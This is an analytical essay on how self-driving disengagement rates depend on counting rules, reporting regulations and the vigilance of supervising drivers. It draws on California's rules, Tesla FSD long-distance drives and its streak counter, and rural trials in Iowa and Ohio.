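Suppose a crew drives 500 automated miles on two-lane asphalt and gravel and logs 25 disengagements. The table applies three counting rules to the same log. Here, a takeover is safety-related if the driver or the system ended automated driving because continuing might have hurt someone.

| What happened | Every disengagement | Safety-related only | Contact on replay |
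|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the day's destination or parked | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped to refuel or clean the sensors | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver lost patience behind a tractor | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Car took a wrong turn or headed for a closed road | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Driver disliked the car's position on gravel or near a crest | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Car braked late or not at all | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| System gave up control | 2 | 2 | 0 |
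| **Total** | **25** | **10** | **1** |
| **Miles per disengagement** | **20** | **50** | **500** |

The rate rises 25-fold even though the car drove no differently, and Tesla claimed an improvement of the same size for version 15. Nothing indicates that Tesla changed how it counts takeovers between versions, but nobody outside the company can rule that out.

The middle column depends most on judgement. A stricter crew might count only takeovers in which the driver had to act at once or the system disengaged on its own. That would remove the five takeovers prompted by unease on gravel and near crests, and double the average distance between takeovers to 100 miles. A more lenient crew might add the wrong turns if one of them led towards a washed-out bridge. Two people should therefore classify the entries separately, without seeing the running total, and report how often they disagreed.

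The 500-mile figure in the last column is based on a single event, the encounter with the tractor in the sample record. If the engineers had assumed that the farmer would brake half a second earlier, the replay might have shown no contact, leaving no event to divide the miles by.

Someone estimating how often they will have to touch the controls on such a trip needs the figure of 20. An engineer checking whether the system's faults are becoming rarer needs the 50, with its definition held constant. The 500 is the closest to a crash rate, but it provides very little information after such a short drive. Anyone who publishes one of these figures should also publish the table.

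### California's two definitions

California's old rule covered takeovers after detected failures and those that "the safe operation of the vehicle" required, but companies decided for themselves when safety required one. A company could replay the event in simulation and argue that the takeover was unnecessary if the simulated car hit nothing, while a more cautious company could report every takeover prompted by unease. Mehta and colleagues quote the rule's wording but then use a much broader definition, describing any driver input that interrupts lane keeping or cruise control as a disengagement.

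The written explanations revealed little about these differences. Companies reused their own templates, so Ward found only 312 different descriptions among the 6,584 reports for 2023.

California's 2026 rule covers a takeover only if the test driver is responding to a system failure. A draft that the DMV published early that year defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". In its final reasons, the DMV calls it a "malfunction or degradation". Companies must report these takeovers every month, even if there were none, starting 120 days after the rules take effect. Each entry gives the date, time, coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres) and a plain-language cause under a standard category such as software, weather or construction. Companies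 must separately report when a driverless test vehicle becomes immobilised.

This definition also leaves room for judgement. Suppose the software brakes properly for 99 tractors and late for the hundredth. Nothing has broken, and a company could say the system drives reliably on a sustained basis. But the standard categories include the actions of other road users, which suggests the department expects companies to report some failures that begin outside the car. These are the results from the invented log under each reading.

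| Rule | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5 takeovers, 100 miles each | 10 takeovers, 50 miles each |
| New | 2 takeovers, 250 miles each | 5 takeovers, 100 miles each |

A narrow reading of the old rule counts the two takeovers when the system gave up control and the three when it braked late. A broad reading also counts the five prompted by unease. The new rule excludes those five on any reading, and a narrow reading of it also excludes the three for late braking. The tractor encounter, the only event in the log that ended in contact on replay, would then go unreported.

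### Why California changed its rule

The California DMV's draft of April 2025 still included disengagement reports, and manufacturers opposed expanding them. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, summarises their case. They saw no connection between disengagements and safety, and said they now relied on more direct measures that compare a system with a human driver. They also argued that disengagements, immobilised vehicles and system failures all capture essentially the same thing, a vehicle reaching a "minimal risk condition". A minimal risk condition is a stable state, such as being stopped on the shoulder, that reduces the risk of a crash.

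The last argument is weak. A driver who takes the wheel of a moving van because it is about to run a red light has not taken over a vehicle in a minimal risk condition. Companies would also have had no reason to prefer one of the three measures if they were all the same. In its final reasons, the California DMV instead wrote that the system stops driving in all three cases, but that disengagements also include those that drivers make for voluntary or routine reasons, particularly during tests with a driver on board. It wanted data on performance problems that excluded "operational decisions or conservative safety practices."

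This is a better argument, but the department overstates it by wrongly claiming that the old rule required companies to report every deactivation, even routine ones. Its complaint is fairer about precautionary takeovers. According to an earlier study that Ward reviews, test drivers started 80% of the disengagements reported up to 2020, because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they didn't trust the car enough to wait. A public ranking based on such a count also gives companies a reason to discourage drivers from taking over, which a safety regulator should not want.

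The case for keeping the reports is that voluntary takeovers reveal mistakes the system doesn't detect. Researchers also used the old reports for studies across companies. One study in Ward's review found that, in reports up to November 2018, cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways and interstates. Another, with data up to 2019, found that system-initiated disengagements became less common as companies gained experience, while driver-initiated ones stayed frequent.

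Ward's own analysis grouped the 2023 descriptions by wording and attributed 1,926 of the 6,584 disengagements (29%) to wrong predictions that led the car to plan a poor manoeuvre. The companies' templates heavily influence that figure, since a single phrase could account for hundreds of reports. But companies could leave out wrong predictions under the new rule, because the software was running normally when it made them.

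Researchers who tried to turn the reports filed up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios found that many lacked the information to reconstruct what had happened. That was a reason to improve the form. The department could have required the time, coordinates and standard causes used in the new reports for every unplanned takeover, kept the old field for who started it, and not published a total for each company. This would have meant more work for companies, though much of the data can come from the vehicle's log. As things stand, the public won't learn how often test drivers on California's rural roads took over because a car misjudged a tractor or a deer, unless the developer decides to call the misjudgement a malfunction.

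## How the supervising driver changes the count

Most entries in a takeover log begin with one person's judgement, whatever the counting rule. On the Iowa gravel, the supervising driver let the van pass a large semi by itself, then took over for a pickup five days later. Depending on how cautious they were, another driver might have taken over both times or not at all. A disengagement rate therefore reflects both the system and its supervisor. The same is true of Tesla's collision figures for supervised driving, such as the 40–69% reduction in major collisions on its *Article 39* dashboard.

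Differences between supervisors may partly explain why two sets of 2024 figures for Tesla's FSD disagree. The professional testing firm AMCI found 13 miles between interventions, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. Crowdsourced records of more than 14,000 miles showed 31 miles between disengagements and 174 between critical ones. Professional testers may well step in sooner than owners who like the system enough to track it. But AMCI also counted interventions, a wider category than disengagements, and may have driven harder roads, so the gap can't all be due to the supervisors.

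### Unneeded takeovers and missed failures

A supervisor can take over when the system would have coped, which is an *unneeded takeover*. A supervisor can also leave alone a mistake that needed correcting, which is a *missed failure*. Unneeded takeovers make the system look worse than it is, and missed failures make it look better:

miles per disengagement = miles driven ÷ (failures caught + unneeded takeovers)

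Suppose a car makes ten mistakes that need correcting in 1,000 miles. These four invented supervisors would give it very different rates.

| Supervisor | Failures caught | Unneeded takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Attentive | 9 | 6 | 67 |
| Tired | 5 | 1 | 167 |
| Determined not to touch the controls | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

The car fails once every 100 miles in every row, yet the worst supervisor records the most miles per disengagement. A supervisor who caught seven of ten failures and made three unneeded takeovers would record exactly 100 miles per disengagement, but only because the unneeded takeovers offset the three missed failures.

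Unnecessary takeovers are easier to find afterwards than missed failures. A developer can replay each takeover in simulation and remove those that made no difference. A missed failure has no log entry to replay, and it usually causes no damage, because another driver brakes or the road is empty. Correcting the log by replay alone can therefore only raise miles per disengagement.

### Attention, trust and reaction time

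In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps, and to press a key whenever it made a double step. The share of double steps they caught fell within the first half-hour. Later laboratory studies found that people also miss more signals when signals are rare. Supervising a good self-driving system on an empty road is a similar job. A driver on an interstate has more to look at than a clock face, though, so the size of Mackworth's drop doesn't apply to driving.

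If rarer failures are easier to miss, a system's measured disengagement rate can improve faster than its driving. Suppose an update cuts failures from ten to two per 1,000 miles, and the supervisor, with less to do, now catches half of them instead of nine in ten. Not counting unneeded takeovers, recorded disengagements fall ninefold, from nine to one per 1,000 miles, while failures fall only fivefold.

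Experience with a system has a similar effect. For a 2021 study, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film 20 volunteers who drove lent cars for a month. Half had a Range Rover that kept its distance from the car ahead, and half had a Volvo that could also steer within its lane. After a month with the steering system, Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention, such as taking their hands off the wheel or using a phone, as they were at the start. The sample was small and the systems were much simpler than today's, so the study is better evidence that inattention increases with experience than of how much it would increase in a modern Tesla.

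The extreme case is a supervisor who falls asleep. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The 22-year-old driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that nobody has yet confirmed this from the car's data. It calls the loss of vigilance that comes with a system that usually works "automation complacency".

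Even an alert driver needs time to react. California's early reporting rule required companies to state how long the test driver took to take over after the car warned of a failure. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, pooled the first reports and found an average of 0.83 seconds, which was similar across companies. Averages calculated from the early reports range up to about 0.87 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 26 or 27 metres in that time.

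Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers reacted more slowly as test miles accumulated, which they interpreted as growing trust. Drivers who had experienced more automatic disengagements were more likely to take over by choice, so visible faults seem to reduce trust again. Both findings come from companies' own reports on paid test drivers who expected problems.

The 0.83 seconds is also a best case, because it is measured from the car's warning. Drivers take longer when they have to notice for themselves that the car is drifting or has not detected a tractor, and no log records when the fault began. The work-zone simulation by Xu, Song and colleagues gave drivers ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, more than ten times as long.

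### A crash on Interstate 35

At about 3 p.m. on 14 April 2025, a 2024 Tesla Model Y travelling south on Interstate 35 near Pattonsburg, in rural Missouri, ran off the west side of the road and struck a guardrail. The driver, a 64-year-old woman, died at the scene. The local news report reproduced in flyingpenguin's *MO Tesla Kills One in “Veered” Crash* (2025) doesn't mention driver assistance.

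Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* matches the crash to a report Tesla filed with NHTSA. Carmakers must report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Tesla reported a fatal collision with a fixed object at 73 mph in a 70 mph zone. The county, month, model and time all fit, and Electrek found no other fatal Tesla crash on that stretch that month.

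The match is convincing, but it does not show what happened in the car. Tesla blacked out the narrative and the software version, so Electrek cannot tell, despite the headline, whether the car was running FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. Given the 30-second window, the driver could have taken over just before the impact. She may also have fallen ill or asleep. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* raises both explanations for two other deaths in Teslas.

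A Model Y in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. If the system steers it to the right at an angle of two degrees at 73 mph and the driver does not react, it crosses the line in 0.8 seconds and a three-metre shoulder in another 2.6 seconds. A driver who is looking ahead can correct the drift, but one who has just looked down at the screen may not.

If the supervising driver misses a drift and dies in the resulting crash, a counter that registers only steering and pedal inputs will add the trip's miles to the total without recording a disengagement. This raises the average miles per disengagement, whereas the same fault would have lowered it if the driver had caught the drift and taken over. A tester should record the crash as a disengagement because it ends automated driving.

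Crash records don't reliably make up for what disengagement counts miss. The office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned in a letter that Tesla receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication system, so the company's figures may leave out some of the worst crashes.

A supervisor can also make things worse. In June 2026 a Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver had engaged FSD, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. But he then pressed the accelerator to 100%, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026), and the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it hit the house. He said he had passed out.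 An automatic tally of driver inputs would count this override against FSD, although nothing in the preliminary findings suggests that FSD made a mistake.

### Three long drives

Since late 2025, Tesla owners have reported very long drives on FSD 14 without an intervention. David Moss, who sells lidar scanners, drove a Model 3 from Los Angeles to South Carolina in December 2025 and later reported a streak of more than 20,000 miles. In January 2026 Alex Roy, an investor and former motoring journalist, crossed the country with two others in a Model S. The table draws on Teslarati's *Tesla FSD takes owner on a 20,000+ mile joy ride* (2026), an earlier Teslarati article on the December drive, and Hurd's *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (2026).

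| | Moss, December 2025 | Moss, to July 2026 | Roy's team, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach | Many trips, including Vancouver to Halifax | Redondo Beach to Manhattan |
| Distance | 2,732 miles | More than 20,000 miles | 3,081 miles |
| Time | 2 days 20 hours | Several months | 58 hours 22 minutes |
| Software | FSD 14.2.1.25 | More than one version | FSD 14.2.2.3 |
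| Evidence | Car data, travel logs | Car data, Tesla's on-screen counter | Video from two cameras |

Moss used a strict definition of disengagement for the December drive, claiming none "of any kind", including for parking and at chargers. According to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Driver Logs 11,000 Miles Without Touching the Wheel*, he told Business Insider that he had not touched the wheel or pedals at all. Business Insider checked the car's data and his travel logs for 25 November to 31 December, when he drove more than 11,000 miles.

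The regular check on his figures is the FSD Database, a tracker that reads data directly from the car and records disengagements to a tenth of a mile. Omar Qazi, a Tesla influencer who posts as Whole Mars Catalog, runs it. Basenor's *Top FSD Tester* (2026) reports that Qazi argued on that account in May 2026 that FSD was ready for unsupervised operation in customers' cars. His opinion doesn't make his data wrong, but he is not impartial.

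Nobody has published how many of Moss's miles were on interstates, city streets or two-lane roads. DIY Wrap Club, a commercial blog that interviewed him, describes Manhattan traffic, parking garages, 80 mph winds in Wyoming and rural roads where the car squeezed past mobile homes on trailers. Those scenes come from the whole autumn streak, not just the drive between Los Angeles and Myrtle Beach, and Wyoming is far from any reasonable route between the two cities.

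Moss's later streak stood at 8,767 miles on 12 June 2026 and passed 20,000 by 27 July, an average of about 250 miles a day. At a city average of 25 mph, that would take ten hours a day, so most of those miles were probably on highways. He also thanked three co-drivers, so the streak covers one car with several supervisors, who may have differed in how readily they took over.

Roy's route was almost entirely interstate. It followed I-10 into Arizona and I-40 to Oklahoma City, then continued through St Louis to the Northeast, where the car hit snow squalls. Hurd's average speed of 64 mph excludes the 10 hours and 11 minutes the car spent charging, and a car can only average that speed while moving if it hardly leaves the highway.

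The headline figure for Roy's drive is zero interventions, but Hurd also reports one disengagement, when Roy touched the wheel by accident. The accident doesn't reflect badly on the software, but if every disengagement counts, the rate is one in 3,081 miles. A reader who saw only the headline would not know that the team had excluded one.

Both drivers changed their routes to avoid disengagements. Roy's team left one member at a rest stop in western Pennsylvania and then drove a 90-minute detour to collect him, because turning back sooner would have meant switching FSD off. Moss planned his route around border checkpoints and other places that would force a disengagement, which added miles, according to DIY Wrap Club.

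On another occasion, people brought a charger to Moss's car, and one of them posted that they "didn't want to risk any non-FSD mileage". The AGI Friday post *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention* presents this as a sign that the record was fragile. A commenter objected that Moss had been visiting a test track without a charger and had otherwise used Tesla's charging network, and the blogger accepted that such a delivery happened at most once.

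By the test in the previous section, takeovers at a checkpoint would not count against the system, because even a perfect system would have to deal with an officer. Moss could have taken over, logged the reason and left the takeover out of the rate. But any takeover, even an excusable one, would have ended his streak.

### The streak counter

In May 2026, Tesla began showing owners how far they had driven on FSD since their last intervention. The display arrived with version 14.3.3, according to the enthusiast site Tesla Oracle (2026), and a separate screen stores the owner's longest run. A month later, the car began showing confetti at 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* (2026). The article also calls Moss's miles an "unsupervised driving streak", although he was supervising throughout.

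It isn't clear exactly what resets the counter. Tesla Oracle lists taking the wheel, braking, and pressing the accelerator to escape a situation "for safety reasons", though a pedal sensor can't detect why the driver pressed it. Teslarati lists braking, wrenching the wheel and cancelling navigation. Tesla North mentions security gates and drive-throughs, which many owners have to drive through manually. These accounts don't establish whether 1,000 miles on the counter means 1,000 miles without any human input.

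The longer a run, the more the driver loses by intervening. Braking for a doubtful gap loses a driver little at 20 miles but months of effort at 19,000, even though the gap is equally dangerous. The experienced FSD tester Chuck Cook objected on the day the counter appeared that it "incentivizes not disengaging when it might be necessary." The pressure is useful when it prevents unneeded takeovers, but drivers often can't tell at the time which takeovers are unneeded, so it will also lead to missed failures.

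Tesla has added other small deterrents to taking over. Since version 14.3.2, a driver who takes over gets a menu that asks for a reason, such as "Preference", "Comfort" or "Critical", and Wheel Front complains that there is no way to dismiss it. The labels could make a useful log if Tesla published the totals and its definitions. Business Ghana's *Tesla adds streaks other stats* describes an earlier feature that counted consecutive days of FSD use. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* predicts that this feature will encourage people to use the system where they shouldn't.

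Tesla has also publicly suggested that drivers can pay less attention. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company about remarks that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and lead to fewer "nags", the alerts that tell drivers to watch the road. Topka (2025) was concerned that such claims conflict with a Level 2 system. Electrek (2026) reported that Elon Musk, later asked whether drivers could text while using FSD, replied that it depended on the surrounding traffic, although texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every state.

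No published study compares drivers with and without the counter, so its effect on takeovers is unknown. Tesla could easily measure the effect by hiding the counter from a random half of its customers and comparing how often each half brakes.

### What the long drives are evidence of

The drives do show that FSD has improved. If version 14 had needed correcting as often as FSD did in the 2024 crowdsourced records, Moss would have had about 88 disengagements between Los Angeles and Myrtle Beach, 16 of them critical. A driver determined not to intervene can tolerate a clumsy lane change but could hardly ignore 16 emergencies. The car also parked itself at every stop, which the Iowa van couldn't do. Roy's team has the whole trip on video, including the snow, and Hurd says Roy is not a Tesla loyalist.

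Moss has also shown that he will end a streak. His first stopped at 12,961 miles in rural Wisconsin in January 2026, when he took over because of snow and single-digit Fahrenheit temperatures. He told DIY Wrap Club that he would always have disengaged for safety, and he said after the December drive that there had been no close calls.

All the checking concerned whether anyone had touched the controls. Car data can confirm that Moss didn't brake, but not whether he should have. SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (2026) reports that Moss sat through massive potholes and some wandering around parking lots to reach 20,000 miles. Another supervisor could have recorded a dozen takeovers on the same drives. Roy's video could settle some of these questions if people who didn't know the result marked where they would have stepped in.

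Waymo's 2019 Phoenix data suggest how far a car might travel if its supervisor never intervened. Waymo's supervised cars had about one real or simulated contact per 130,000 miles. At that rate, an uncorrected car would have an 86% chance of completing 20,000 miles without touching anything. Yet the company's drivers took over at least 88 times per 20,000 miles. Some of those takeovers were routine, and Phoenix streets differ from Moss's highways. Even so, a car could travel a long way without crashing and still have dozens of moments when a careful test driver would have taken over.

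Selection inflates the record further, because far more people hear about successful drives than failed ones. Roy's January drive was his team's first without an intervention, after repeated attempts with successive FSD versions. He had described one of the earlier attempts in *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record*. In 2025 two other enthusiasts set out from San Diego for the East Coast, but their attempt failed after about 60 miles (Visconti, 2025, *Tesla’s coast-to-coast FSD test ends in failure after just 60 miles*).

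A streak is also a selected part of one driver's mileage. Moss's trip in the autumn of 2025 covered more than 18,700 miles, and the 11,000 that Business Insider checked were the unbroken part. Calculating a rate requires counting the takeovers on the other 7,700 miles and those between his first and second streaks. Several thousand miles without an event are also weak statistical evidence about how often rare, serious events occur, whoever is driving.

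The types of road driven also limit the evidence. Interstates account for almost all of Roy's drive and probably most of Moss's, and neither record has a separate count for gravel, unsignalled left turns or railway crossings. The one takeover that Moss's supporters have described in detail happened in snow on a rural road.

### Rules for supervisors

A test crew can reduce both errors, starting with a written rule for when to take over. "Take over if you feel unsafe" gives every supervisor a different threshold, so a distance is easier to apply consistently. For a stopped vehicle or a stop sign, the crew can calculate the distance at which the supervisor takes over if the car hasn't begun slowing. That distance allows 0.85 seconds to react, followed by firm but normal braking at 3 metres per second squared on asphalt or 2 on loose gravel.

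| Speed | Take over on asphalt if not slowing by | Take over on gravel if not slowing by |
|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | 54 m | 75 m |
| 45 mph | 85 m | 118 m |
| 55 mph | 122 m | 172 m |
| 70 mph | 190 m | Not applicable |

A system that habitually brakes a little later will trigger some unneeded takeovers under this rule, which is acceptable because replay can identify them afterwards. The supervisor can still take over earlier for any reason. People can't judge 122 metres by eye from a moving car, so the crew should practise with markers on a closed road or display the distance on the co-pilot's screen.

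The supervising driver should only watch the road, while a co-pilot keeps the log. Mackworth's volunteers became less attentive within half an hour, so changing drivers every hour is reasonable on a dull interstate. A camera that records where the driver is looking lets the crew report the share of miles with an attentive driver and set aside the rest.

Nobody in the car should see a running total of disengagements, and nobody should earn praise or a bonus for a low one. The team should discuss unnecessary takeovers with the supervisor only as information for the engineers. The crew should fix the route before setting off. At checkpoints and gates, they should take over where necessary and log the reason rather than detour to avoid them. They should also announce each attempt in advance and publish the ones that fail.

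Crews will miss some failures under any of these rules, but they can estimate how many. A second person later reviews the road video in short clips. Some clips end before a takeover and others end at random moments between takeovers, so the reviewer can't tell from the ending whether the driver took over. The reviewer marks every clip in which the car needed correcting under the written rule. Suppose that over 1,000 miles the driver corrected 12 failures, the reviewer marked 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The reviewer found 10 of the driver's 12, or five-sixths. If the reviewer is equally good at finding the failures that the driver missed, then 15 is five-sixths of the total, and the car failed 18 times.

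Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. If the driver also made eight unneeded takeovers, the raw rate is 50 miles per disengagement. Removing those takeovers raises it to 83, and adding the estimated six missed failures lowers it to 56. The true figure is probably lower, because both people will miss faults that are hard to see through glare or dust.

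## What two trials on rural roads in Iowa and Ohio recorded

Two trials on rural roads published takeover records detailed enough to show how much counting rules and supervisors affect the results. The University of Iowa ran one from November 2021 to May 2023, using the van that met the pickup on the gravel curve. The US Department of Transportation funded that $7 million project, according to the university's *Automated Driving Systems (ADS) for Rural America*. The Ohio Department of Transportation led the other with a federal grant, and its partners drove three vans around the small city of Athens from July 2023 to February 2024.

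The prototypes in both trials ran version 5.5 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese internet company Baidu, and their disengagement rates don't describe any system on sale in 2026. In both states, AutonomouStuff provided technical support for the software and Mandli made the detailed maps that the vans followed. A problem that both teams found may therefore come from Apollo rather than from country roads in general.

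### Eighty drives around one Iowa loop

The Iowa route is a 47-mile loop through Iowa City, Riverside, Kalona and Hills. It includes divided highway, two-lane highway with 55 mph traffic, town streets, an unmarked paved road and a gravel road. The team drove the whole loop every time and let the van drive itself on more of it in each phase. Carney's *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* lists the phases: controlled-access highways (10 drives), two-lane highways and ramps (17), towns (13), unmarked roads (10), encounters with a stand-in for a school bus (10), and parking (20).

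The automated share rose from 58% in phase 1 to 93% in phase 3. Much of that rise came from allowing automation on more roads, since the team began with highways and added town streets only in phase 3. By phase 4, automation was off limits only in the parking areas. The table covers the last three phases, with rates calculated from Carney's mileage and takeover counts.

| Phase | Drives | Automated share | Takeovers | Miles per takeover | Without parking and railway crossings |
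|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (October 2022) | 10 | 97.6% | 181 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 (January 2023) | 10 | 98.0% | 191 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 (April–May 2023) | 20 | 98.7% | 259 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

Between phases 5 and 6, the distance between takeovers rose by almost half, from 2.5 to 3.7 miles. Most of that gain disappears in the last column, so it came from parking and railway crossings and is weak evidence of how the van drove along the road.

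A drive could be recorded as 100% automated even if a driver took over. On one night drive in May 2023, the van recorded all 48.03 miles as automated. But Apollo could not reverse, so a driver had to back the van out of the angled parking space in Hills whenever it parked there, and also had to drive it out of the kerbside space in Kalona. Some manual driving was almost certainly too short to register in the mileage.

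### Why the Iowa drivers took over

The table combines the reasons Carney lists for each phase. Its figures are takeovers per ten drives because phase 6 had twice as many drives.

| Reason | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To park | 37 | 40 | 10 |
| To cross railway tracks | 19 | 21 | 0.5 |
| Turning with other vehicles too close | 18 | 27 | 26 |
| To make a turn, no further reason | 29 | 4 | 2 |
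| Van stopped in the middle of a junction | 9 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Unsafe lane change | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Parked vehicle in the lane | 4 | 3 | 13.5 |
| Traffic lights not recognised | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All other voluntary takeovers | 52 | 52 | 55 |

The drop in takeovers to park was a real improvement, because the team spent phase 6 teaching the van to park. Apollo 5.5 could drive forwards into a space only after engineers had drawn it on the map, and they had to draw the Hills space wider than it was. The van parked in 9 of 20 attempts there, 14 of 20 at each of two other stops, and 17 of 20 at a shopping centre. It failed in 26 of the 80 attempts, but Carney counts only 20 takeovers to park.

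In Hills the van hit the kerb six times, which equals the difference. The crew may have let it finish and logged no takeover. Carney also reports no safety-critical events in phase 6, although that category includes crashes. A kerb strike at walking pace is minor, but neither the takeover count nor the safety-critical event count seems to include these six.

The fall in takeovers at railway crossings is harder to attribute to improvements in the van. In phases 4 and 5 the driver took over at crossings about twice per drive, so regularly that it suggests a standing practice at particular crossings. In phase 6 this happened once in 20 drives, but none of the improvements Carney lists for that phase concerns crossings. The Ohio team, which used the same version of Apollo, considered its vans incapable of handling crossings. The Iowa crew may simply have stopped taking over at crossings that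 looked clear.

The mix of labels also changed between phases 4 and 5. Takeovers labelled "To make a right/left turn" fell from 29 to 4, while those in turns with other traffic approaching rose from 18 to 27. Adding both rows gives 47, 31 and 28 takeovers per ten drives. The combined figure is safer to quote because a co-pilot could reasonably have put the same takeover under either label.

All 20 takeovers for unrecognised traffic lights happened on one drive. Carney explains in *Phase 5 (Connected Vehicles) Evaluation Report* that a full computer disk had stopped a map-changing script from finishing, so the van could not recognise the lights. The crew noticed, decided to continue, and took over at junctions with traffic lights. Counting the 20 takeovers as one would raise the phase 5 figure, excluding parking and railway crossings, from 3.6 miles per takeover to about 4.3, which is better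 than phase 6. With that change, the three phases show no clear trend.

Carney counts four forced takeovers in phase 5, three of them on Vine Avenue, where the only forced takeover of phase 4 also occurred. Because the fault came back after engineers shielded the electronics, she concluded that electromagnetic interference probably wasn't the cause. Her list of voluntary takeovers also has four entries reading "Automation failed for unknown reason", so she may have counted the same four events twice. The rate rounds to 2.5 miles per takeover with or without those entries.

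The most dangerous moment of the January drives came on Highway 1, when the van approached a red light at 50 mph and did not slow down, though a semi was already stopped there. A collision warning sounded and the driver braked hard. Carney suggests that the semi hid the traffic light and that the lidar detected the semi late because of the van's speed. The table has no separate row for this takeover, and the total counts it the same as one made to park.

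Of the 39 older or mobility-impaired people who rode in the van in phase 6, 64% agreed beforehand that highly automated vehicles are reliable and 85% agreed afterwards, although the driver took over 13 times on an average drive. The share who believed such vehicles are safer than human drivers fell from 39% to 26%.

### Turning across fast traffic

Every drive followed the same loop, so Carney could count how often the van got through each junction by itself. A turn did not count as completed if the driver stopped the van from pulling out and then switched automation back on to finish it.

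| Junction | Phase 4 (of 10) | Phase 5 (of 10) | Phase 6 (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left onto Highway 22 from a stop sign | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Right onto Highway 1 from a stop sign | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Right onto Highway 6 from a yield sign | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Straight on at a four-way stop in Hills | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Straight on at a four-way stop on Highway 1 | 10 | 9 | 20 |

The van improved at the junction in Hills after the team corrected a mapping fault there. It did not improve at the three turns onto highways with 55 mph traffic, where it completed a combined 17 of 30 attempts in phase 4, 13 of 30 in phase 5 and 33 of 60 in phase 6. Carney attributes the failures to the sensors, since the lidar often detected an oncoming vehicle too late for the turn to be safe.

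The supervising drivers were not comfortable letting the van attempt the Highway 22 turn in phase 5, so the zero there does not represent ten failed attempts. The difference between 4 in 10 and 10 in 20 does not show progress, because a van that could complete the turn exactly half the time would succeed four or fewer times in 38% of ten-drive runs.

A completed turn is also weaker evidence of the van's ability than it looks. Carney gives no detection range for the Iowa van, but the Ohio team measured its vans' range on a test track before they went onto public roads. The State of Ohio's draft *Ohio Rural Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Project Final Evaluation Report* (2024) gives a range of about 50 metres for ordinary cars and adult pedestrians. A car at 55 mph covers that distance in two seconds, and a left turn needs a gap of 7.5 seconds. If the Iowa van's range was no longer than that,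 it could not have detected whether the road was clear for long enough to turn. The supervising driver could see further and let the van go when nothing was coming. The 10 completed turns out of 20 would then depend as much on traffic on Highway 22 as on the van.

The detection range in Ohio was only about 25 metres for truck trailers and child-sized pedestrians. Stopping from 50 mph on dry asphalt takes about 36 metres even with hard braking, so a van with that range can't avoid a stationary trailer at that speed. This fits the near miss with the semi in Iowa. The Ohio testers found that Apollo could not avoid stopped obstacles when driving above 35 mph, and one Ohio route had a 55 mph limit throughout. The driver had to take over whenever a vehicle had stopped on such a road, which was predictable before the trial began.

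The van also did better going straight than turning at junctions with traffic lights. In phase 6 it completed 363 of 380 passes straight through them (96%) and 99 of 140 turns (71%).

### Gravel, dust and a lost satellite position

The van easily kept to roads without painted lines because it steered by its satellite position and its map. It drove the unmarked paved road, Sharon Center Road, earlier than the team had planned. The 45 mph limit there was too fast for the curves and for a hill that hid the road beyond it, so the engineers added virtual speed-limit signs to the map. In phase 4, the van drove itself for 99% of the miles on that road. Carney records one takeover, when the van and a tractor with a wide load were about to reach a narrow bridge at the same time.

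The van also drove 99% of the gravel miles in phase 4. The shifted path gave it a natural line on an empty road, but it met only two oncoming vehicles there in ten drives, the semi and the pickup, which is too few to show how well it handles oncoming traffic. In phase 6 the crew logged one takeover under "gravel" in 20 drives. The supervising drivers were less comfortable on gravel than on the highway in phase 4, but by phase 6 they reported being comfortable on gravel on every drive, so fewer takeovers could reflect a better van or calmer drivers.

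For some hazards, the team could use a better measure, takeovers per encounter, because the co-pilots also flagged encounters with pedestrians, horse-drawn buggies, farm machinery and the like. In phase 6 they flagged 277 such encounters, and the crew attributed 16 takeovers to vulnerable road users, or about one for every 17 encounters. Unlike a rate per mile, this rate stays comparable when there are more buggies on one drive than another.

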